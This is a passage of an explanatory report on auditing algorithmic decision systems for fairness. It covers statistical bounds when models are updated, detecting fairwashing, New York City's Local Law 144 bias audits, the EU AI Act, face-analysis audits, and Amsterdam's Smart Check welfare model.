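± 1.96 × √( 0.25/500 + 0.25/500 ) = ±6.2 points

This holds for a population of ten thousand people or ten million, as long as the sample is random and the model stays the same. A certificate based on this audit is good evidence about one version of the model and the population the auditor sampled.

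An external audit provides little evidence about a model's fairness for a later population. In the earlier advertising example, an unchanged model went from no selection gap to a gap of 10 points because different people applied.

An update to the model can also change the gap, but only as far as it changes decisions. For the same population,

change in the selection gap ≤ share of decisions changed in group a + share changed in group b

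If a new version changes 3% of the decisions in each group, the gap between two groups' rates of favorable decisions can grow by at most 6 percentage points. The auditor can estimate the share of changed decisions by running both versions on a random sample, without knowing any outcomes.

The auditor can guarantee much less without confirming that the model has stayed the same. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a later model that has to agree with the certified one only on the cases the auditor checked. They prove that the largest possible increase in the selection gap is at least

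max( (N − B) / s_max, 0 )

- B is the number of cases the auditor checks.
- s_max is the number of people in the larger group.
- N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if they changed, which are the refusals in the favoured group and the approvals in the other.

Suppose each group has 5,000 people and the model approves 60% of one and 50% of the other, a gap of 0.10. The favoured group has 2,000 refusals and the other has 2,500 approvals, so N is 4,500. The table shows how much the gap could still grow. The middle column uses the formula, which assumes that the auditor checks only cases that count towards N. A random sample includes other cases too, so it leaves more room for the gap to grow.

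| Cases checked, out of 10,000 | Possible increase, best choice of cases | Possible increase, random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 4,500 | 0 | 0.50 |

The bound is exact when the groups are equal in size, as they are here. Verma and colleagues also prove that an auditor who wants the checked cases to reflect the model's overall gap has to accept a larger possible increase.

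An audit of 1,000 people can measure a gap to within about 6 points, provided the model does not change. The gap could still grow by 70 points or more if the model can change in any way outside the checked cases, including ways that no ordinary training method would produce. The theorem also treats the population as a fixed list of people and covers only demographic parity.

In experiments where Verma and colleagues limited the later model to a logistic regression or a small neural network, the gap always grew by less than the theoretical bound. With logistic regression on the COMPAS data, checking about 50 cases left very little room for change. The theorem limits what an auditor can guarantee from one set of checked cases, but it does not predict what happens after a typical audit.

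### Audits of models that keep changing

Organisations often have good reasons to update a model, so a useful audit should allow some changes. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) explain that an earlier method by Yan and Zhang required the new model to agree with the old one on so many cases that it could hardly change. Ajarra and Basu require only that an update preserve the audited property, here the selection gap.

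In one auditing method, the organisation tells the auditor what class of models it may switch to, such as neural networks of a certain size. The auditor then looks for models in that class whose gap is within a tolerance of the current model's gap. These models form the "prospect class", and the organisation can switch to any of them without invalidating the audit result. Weak auditing finds one such model, while strong auditing finds all of them.

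The auditor needs a random sample of people labelled with the current model's decisions, but not their true outcomes. For weak auditing with M candidate models, the number of labels is on the order of

(18 / ε²) × log( 8M / δ )

where ε is the permitted error in the gap and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 1,000 candidates, an error of 10 points and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 22,000 labels. A million candidates would need only about 34,000, but halving the permitted error to 5 points would raise the original figure to about 86,000. These numbers are large because the guarantee covers all the candidates at once. If the organisation has already built the new version, the auditor can measure its gap directly with a much smaller sample.

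When a class contains infinitely many models, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to what Ajarra and Basu call the SP dimension, which measures how many different ways the class can treat two groups. For example, with two inputs, straight-line rules can give three suitably placed people any of the eight possible combinations of decisions. Ajarra and Basu count combinations that treat the two groups alike as one, which leaves five. If a class can reproduce any decisions for any number of people, no number of labels is enough.

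Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS and on student performance data, with a logistic regression as the current model and neural networks or random forests as possible replacements. In their summary of results, the estimated gap with 1,000 labels was off by 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 points for the student data. They also state that the errors stayed below half a point, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The guarantee also assumes that the population stays the same.

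An auditor can also examine past updates. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compare the updated model with the original one on the same new cases in each period. Their measure is

change in disparity = average over all periods of ( |gap of updated model| − |gap of original model| )

An external audit needs cases that were not used to train the model or in any decision to update it. It also needs the true outcomes for those cases, because it measures gaps between groups in true and false positive rates.

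The estimated change in the gap between groups can be biased even with a proper random sample. Suppose the original model's true positive rate is 50% in both groups, and the updated model's rates are 50% and 55%, so the gap grows by 5 points. With 2,000 cases from the first group and 500 from the second in each period, the estimated increase averages 3 points, because chance makes the original model's gap look larger than zero. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate less variable but does not remove the bias.

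The choice of confidence interval matters too. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits and compared two standard ways of calculating intervals from the same bootstrap samples. The two methods gave intervals with the same width but different centres. Ceross and Zhu treated changes smaller than half a point as immaterial.

| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |
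| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |

The remaining audits were inconclusive. Of the 43 wrong conclusions, 13 were that updating had reduced the gap when it had not. The basic interval gave more definite answers, but an auditor using it would also have made more mistakes.

Testing two versions of a model on the same people can cancel out much of the sampling error, as an earlier section described, but Ceross and Zhu show that this depends on the direction of the gaps. If the versions favour different groups, using the same people can make the estimated change less precise. Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting each group's rates, because an update can narrow a gap by making the model worse for the better-served group.

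### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

An auditor may have to query the model through an interface the organisation provides for audits. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that if the answers from this interface satisfy the fairness rule, the interface alone cannot show whether customers receive the same answers. The auditor needs a second source that the organisation does not control, or at least cannot tailor to the auditor, such as the customer website. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one.

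The sources need not match perfectly. In one example, the audit interface records gender, while the public one contains only first names. A simple rule guesses gender from the names with 94.2% accuracy. In 127 comparisons, even an honest organisation would produce about seven mismatches, so the auditor would investigate only if there were more than 12.

In a simulation with census income data, the auditor made 750 queries and cross-checked 127 of them. The paper reports a 70% chance of detecting a difference just large enough to make an unfair model appear fair. Its formula gives almost certain detection for the same values, so the exact figure is doubtful. More importantly, the accuracy of the name rule must come from an outside source, such as a census. If the organisation supplied that accuracy and understated it, real discrepancies could look like ordinary errors. Even a reliable mismatch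 shows only that the sources differ, which a technical fault could cause.

Auditors can also get data from people affected by a model, who have a legal right in the EU and the UK to request their own data from an organisation. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, describes these requests as a way to supplement what auditors can observe from outside. The people who volunteer their records are rarely a random sample, so the records are more useful for checking individual decisions than for estimating a gap between groups.

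Logs of model versions make such checks much more informative. They should record when each version was in use, its decision cut-off and the steps that prepare its inputs, since changing any of these can change decisions. Ceross and Zhu point out that two versions can agree on every case in a sample and still differ elsewhere, so only records can establish that they are identical.

An auditor with a stored copy of the certified version can also make unannounced checks of real decisions. They take a random sample of recent decisions, run the certified version on the same inputs, and count the mismatches. If 5% of decisions differ, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch. If 300 random decisions in a group all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the group's decisions differ. If fewer than 1% differ in each of two groups, the actual selection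 gap between them is within 2 percentage points of the gap the certified version would have produced for the same people.

This guarantee is much stronger than the one in Verma and colleagues' theorem because the auditor chooses the cases after the organisation has made the decisions. The auditor needs a complete list of decisions to sample from, and the guarantee covers only the period of the check. If the applicants have changed, the auditor must measure the gap again. Repeated measurement increases the risk of a false alarm, which the betting test described earlier can control.

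An organisation can allow these checks without handing over its model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through a restricted interface or in a secure room on the developer's premises, under legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. Amsterdam gave journalists remote access to its welfare model.

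## Bias audits required by law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

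The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each employer judges for itself whether the law applies.

### The impact ratio

The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two:

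impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The table shows four of the 14 combined groups in a worked example from the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
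| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Only the last group falls below 0.8, and its ratio would have been 0.90 if the employer had selected one more of these 17 women. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These women make up 0.7%, so an auditor could lawfully omit the only ratio below 0.8 in the city's example. The summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate.

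For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. If 100 people from each of two groups apply and half of each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the 20 highest scorers all belong to one group and the employer interviews only those 20, nobody from the other group gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They found the same weakness in real recruitment data.

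### What the law does not require

The impact ratio measures how far a tool is from demographic parity, and the law does not require error rates. The lender in the first section would have a ratio of 0.77 despite its equal error rates. Few employers could calculate error rates, because they have no outcomes for rejected applicants. The audit also leaves out age and disability.

The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, explains that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit. An employer can therefore keep using a tool after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The employer does not have to monitor the tool between audits, and the yearly deadline stays the same even if the vendor updates the tool.

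A yearly audit does not guarantee recent data, because the city sets no limit on how old the data can be. Suppose an auditor completes a report in July 2024 using applications from 2022. The employer may rely on it until July 2025, when every application will be at least two and a half years old. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found reports from 2024 that appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports they replaced.

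Employers may also rely on data pooled from several users of the same tool, provided they contribute their own data or have never used the tool. Suppose 20 employers each contribute data on 500 applicants from each of two groups. Nineteen select half of each group, while one selects half of group a and 30% of group b. The pooled selection rates are 50% and 49%, so all 20 employers can publish a ratio of 0.98, including the one whose own ratio is 0.60.

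If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined statistical significance or specified what test data must look like. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used scores from a random number generator. If such scores don't depend on group, the ratios in a large sample will be close to 1 regardless of how the real tool behaves.

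### What employers have published

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that employers must give applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

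These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may have posted the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

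Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

The two studies' results differ in large part because the first counts individual impact ratios and the second counts whole audits. In the first, nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, while in the second, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would have at least one.

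Employers can decide not to publish their audits, so neither figure measures how biased hiring tools are. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then kept the report private. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues know of an employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Withholding a report may be rational, because the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

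Missing demographic data make the published ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some people whose race or sex was unknown. If x applicants are unknown, and all of them might belong to one group, that group's selection rate lies between

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 people from group a and 45 of 100 from group b, a ratio of 0.90, and doesn't know the group of another 20 applicants. Group b's selection rate could be anywhere from 37.5% to 54.2%, and its ratio from 0.75 to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They consider the extreme case unlikely, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as known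 ones.

Some auditors also used the wrong comparison group. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the denominator is the highest selection rate, but 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1. This mistake makes the other groups' results look better. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third group's correct ratio is 0.70. Dividing by the second group's rate instead raises it to 0.84.

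The published audits are of little use for tracking fairness drift. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The reports did not reliably identify the tool's version. A reader who sees a ratio change from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore cannot tell whether the tool changed, the applicants changed, or the auditor chose different data.

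### What auditors experienced

*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts during the law's first six months. Most of the auditors supported the law's aims but did not think it worked well. They found the arithmetic easy but had trouble getting the data. The law puts duties on employers, but the tools' vendors often hold the records and have no duty to share them. One auditor called vendor cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance.

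The rules also make manipulation possible. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily select rows of data that give excellent results. The city bars auditors from inferring applicants' race or sex, but interviewees reported that some auditors still guessed them from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the US population is.

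Auditors also disagreed about what independence required. Some sold advice on reducing bias to the companies they audited, while others thought an auditor should only give a verdict. A few employers had assigned the audit to another of their own departments. The final rule excludes anyone with an employment relationship with the employer, so these internal audits should not count.

These interviews cannot show how common each problem is, but they help explain the published reports. Auditors who depend on employers and vendors for data and payment have limited power to insist on a better audit.

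### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls to its hotline never reached the department. An operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

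The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison does not cover employers that published nothing.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and to inspect tools in use where appropriate. But it declined to search for violations beyond those in complaints, and it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

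The agency has become more active in 2026. WilmerHale's November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), describes more funding and staff and a more aggressive approach under Commissioner Sam Levine. This evidence concerns the agency's work in general, not hiring audits in particular. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city is also developing a broader strategy on how AI affects workers. The audit requirements appear unchanged, since the agency's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still refers to the 2021 law and the original rule.

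The law has changed some employers' behaviour despite little enforcement. *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) found that some had stopped using AI hiring tools. The law does not require these employers to check whether their decisions are fairer without the tools.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the duties of the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from those of the deployer, which uses it. The table compares the Act's main duties for a hiring tool with those in New York.

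| | EU AI Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in data | Provider must examine the data for biases likely to cause discrimination, and act to prevent and reduce them | No duty |
| Accuracy | Provider must reach an appropriate level and declare it in the instructions | No duty |
| Monitoring | Provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | New audit each year |
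| Response to a risk | Deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and authorities | No duty |
| Who checks | Provider assesses its own system | Independent auditor |
| Public results by group | Not required | Required |

The Act is much better suited to a changing population. Providers must keep checking that their systems meet the requirements and must repeat the formal assessment after a substantial modification. Deployers that control the input data must make sure the data are relevant and representative. Providers of systems that continue to learn in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

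However, the Act does not name a fairness measure, specify how often to calculate it or set a maximum gap between groups. A provider could report stable overall accuracy while the error rate for a small group rises. Detecting that rise requires data on group membership, but the Act lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias only under strict conditions. Technical standards may eventually make the duties more specific, but until then much depends on how providers interpret them.

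The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its original timetable applied the duties in the table to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for such systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties apply in December 2026 only if that postponement did not become law in time, which organisations can check in the EU's Official Journal.

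Even after the duties start, the original Act exempts most systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, and sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A private employer's hiring tool could therefore stay exempt for years if its design remained the same, even if the applicant pool changed enough to create a large fairness gap.

Canada imposes a more direct duty on its federal institutions. A 2019 directive that Cen and Alur describe requires them to complete an impact assessment before using an automated decision system, and to update the assessment on a schedule and when the system changes. They must also test and monitor the system for unintended bias and unfair impact. The directive does not cover private employers or lenders.

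### Public tests of face analysis software

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known evidence that outside audits can change a product. Buolamwini and Gebru needed no permission from Microsoft, IBM or the Chinese company Face++ to test their software, which classifies a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin type. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

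*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First test, 2017 | Second test, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study had released better versions of their software, which improved most for the group it had served worst. The two companies not in that study had higher error rates than any of the three. Sampling error cannot explain this pattern, since the interval around Amazon's figure is only about ±6 points.

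The comparison is weaker evidence that public naming caused the improvement, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may have improved over the same period from an even worse start. The named companies may also have already been working on new versions. Still, the timing and size of the improvements for darker-skinned women make it likely that the first study contributed.

Both tests used the same photographs, so the improvement might have been smaller on other images. There is also little sign that the improvement extended to related products. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley and colleagues tested software that locates faces, including products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, on deliberately degraded photographs. They found more errors for older people and people with darker skin.

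It is hard to tell whether the original gains lasted, because two of the three companies withdrew the products. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that inferred gender.

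## Amsterdam's welfare model: explanation, testing, correction and a live trial

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The model was interpretable by design. The city tested it for bias, corrected the largest gaps and then tried it on real applications, where the gaps reversed. Journalists audited the results.

### The model and its training data

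When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can refer it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this first check. More than half of investigations found no wrongdoing, and the city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them.

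Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a contribution from each input. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It dropped some inputs after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients. The council still opposed the project and in March 2022 called on the city to stop it.

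The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Smart Check therefore learned to tell justified from unjustified suspicions among people caseworkers had already flagged, but in use it would score every applicant. The city also admitted that the labels depended partly on the judgement of whoever assigned them.

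The readable design did let reviewers reject flags that had weak grounds. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch law article, describes a six-question checklist that staff used to review flagged applications. One question was whether the three most important data points clearly indicated that an application was unlawful. However, the city could only find out how often the model wrongly flagged women or foreigners by counting the cases.

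### The first bias test

In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the original model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

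The table shows the original model's results by nationality. Lighthouse Reports published the first four rows, and the last two follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (share of flags that were wrong) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
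| Base rate (share worth investigating) | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 44% | 59% |

Among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch people were much more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so an auditor who looked only at the false discovery rate would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people. The base rates are close to those in the training data, which suggests that these figures describe past investigations more than ordinary applications.

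The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias to the model, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

### The city's choice of measure

The city decided to equalize the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of each whole group. With p as the base rate,

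share wrongly flagged = FPR × (1 − p)

Officials chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The measure is easier to calculate in a live system than a false positive rate, because it requires only the number of applicants in each group and the verdicts on flagged applications. For a false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order, and staff do not investigate most of them.

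However, wrongly flagging an equal share of each group does not protect honest applicants equally. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group at the base rates in the table, the false positive rates would be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones. The non-Dutch rate is higher because a smaller share of that group has applications that are in order.

The measure also changes with the base rate, even if the model's error rates stay the same. If the base rate were 7% in both groups, the original model, with the same false positive rates, would wrongly flag 24% of Dutch applicants and 41% of non-Dutch ones, a gap of 17 points instead of the 4 in the table. Testing on data with a high share of suspicious cases can therefore make this gap look much smaller than it would be among ordinary applicants.

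### Reweighting and its side effects

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. It did not try to correct gaps by sex or any other characteristic.

On test data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also closed. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

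But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, were put at a greater disadvantage. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that this bias would be hard to detect.

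Lighthouse Reports wrongly claims that the trade-off between measures is mathematically guaranteed and that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. The impossibility results rule out only exact equality, and the city's own figures would provide a counterexample if officials had cancelled a random quarter of the original model's flags on non-Dutch applicants.

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Before | After |
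|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 points | 5.2 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 7.1 points |
| True positive rate | 14.8 points | 0 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |

Four gaps shrink and the fifth stays the same. This would be a bad policy because it uses nationality directly and ignores a quarter of the justified flags on non-Dutch applicants. But it shows that the trade-off is not inevitable.

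The city could even have equalized its chosen measure, the flag rate and the false discovery rate all at once, because

share wrongly flagged = flag rate × false discovery rate

If the model flagged 35% of each group and 40% of the flags in each group were wrong, it would wrongly flag 14% of each group. This is possible with base rates of 47% and 60%, although the false positive rates would still differ, at 26% and 35%. The larger gap in false discovery rates resulted from how this particular correction worked.

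### The live pilot

In 2023, the city began piloting the reweighted model on new applications, but sources differ on the dates. Lighthouse Reports puts the pilot between June and August, while Çapkurt and the project account on openresearch.amsterdam give April to August. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page gives April to July, with an end date in September.

Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). Staff reviewed each flagged application before anyone began a full investigation, and a different employee made the final decision about benefits. Applicants could opt out of the scoring, but nobody did.

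The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that most of the gaps it examined had reversed since the original model's first test.

Accounts differ on how efficient the model was. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation hardly changed. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The evaluation's bias analysis was inconclusive.

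Part of the disagreement may come from the lack of a good comparison. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The joint investigation instead describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. If caseworkers did not select applications independently, any comparison with them had to use applications from another period.

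### Possible causes of the reversal

Chance is the simplest explanation for at least part of the reversal. Lighthouse Reports gives no confidence interval for the 22% figure, but a rough one can be calculated. If half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a 22% difference would mean that the model wrongly flagged about 112 women and 92 men, or 14.2% of the women and 11.6% of the men. The gap is 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of ±3.3 points, so it could easily be zero. With the same even split of women and men, a 22% difference would be statistically significant only if more than about three quarters of the flags were wrong.

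Several gaps reversed at once, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern. But the eight groupings that Lighthouse Reports examined are not independent pieces of evidence, because they overlap heavily. They include three age limits, two definitions of nationality and two of parenthood.

Different base rates must have affected the city's measure, but they probably cannot explain the reversal by nationality on their own. Suppose the reweighted model had equal shares of wrong flags at the base rates in the first test, and its false positive rates then stayed the same. The gap would reverse only if the base rate were far higher among non-Dutch applicants than among Dutch ones. If it was 7% for Dutch applicants, it would have to exceed 29% for the others. With equal base rates, the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, the opposite of what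 happened.

The false positive rates may have changed because the pilot's applicants differed from those in the test data. For example, if Dutch applicants in the pilot had more previous addresses, and the model scored extra addresses as a risk, it would have wrongly flagged more of them. Analysts could check this by comparing the 15 inputs for each group before and during the pilot. An interpretable model makes the check easier because analysts can add up how much each change raised or lowered the group's scores.

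The labels may have changed too. The training labels came from past investigations, while experts re-examined flagged applications in the first test and staff reviewed them with a checklist in the pilot. Suppose the model flags 26% of each group, but reviewers reject 50% of the flags on Dutch applicants and 40% of those on non-Dutch applicants. The measured share of applicants wrongly flagged is then 13% for the Dutch group and 10.4% for the non-Dutch group, which makes the Dutch figure 25% higher. The city's measure cannot show whether the model made more mistakes on Dutch applicants or the reviewers were more lenient towards them.

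There is some indirect evidence that the applicants or labels changed. In the pilot, the model's errors fell mainly on women and Dutch applicants, as the caseworkers' errors had in the city's earlier test. The model and the caseworkers selected applications differently, but both drew on ordinary applicants, and city staff judged both sets of results. This is only suggestive, because small samples could also produce the match.

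The threshold was probably too low for ordinary applications. Suppose half of the training cases and 7% of new applications were worth investigating, and the data were otherwise alike. An application with a score of 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city could easily have reduced the excess flags by raising the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. A higher threshold could have widened or narrowed the gap between groups, depending on how each group's scores were distributed.

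The correction may also have gone too far. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups with higher base rates. This result does not explain the reversal in Amsterdam's first test, where the non-Dutch group had the higher base rate but the wrong flags shifted towards Dutch applicants. According to the paper, the size and direction of the effect depend on the data.

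The city could run the original model on the pilot applications to separate the effect of the correction from that of new data. If it also wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants, something about the applicants or the labels had probably changed. If it still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, reweighting would be the more likely cause. Reviewers would have to judge any applications that only the original model flagged, and the small sample would remain a problem.

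### The outside audit

Lighthouse Reports requested documents, code and data in January 2023, before the pilot. The city quickly provided its code and documentation, and later several versions of the model. The journalists could enter made-up applicants and see how each version scored them, but they needed data about real people to measure gaps between groups.

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. These were confusion matrices for eight groupings on the training and test data, the first-test data and the pilot data. They covered the model before and after reweighting.

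This audit found problems that the city's analysis had missed, such as the higher rate of wrong flags for applicants with children. A spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. The journalists published their code and aggregate data, so others can check their calculations.

They also report several limits. The city could have supplied incorrect or invented figures, although the journalists saw no sign of this and the results largely matched internal reports. More seriously, the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and the results for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding error. The conclusions were substantively the same, but the exact size of the improvement from reweighting is uncertain.

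Totals for one characteristic at a time also do not resolve de Zwart's concern about intersecting groups. To examine non-Dutch women, for example, the journalists would have had to ask the city for a separate table, and few of the 1,582 pilot applicants might have belonged to such a group.

### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he would stop the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. *The Limits of Ethical AI* instead dates the end of the project to autumn 2024.

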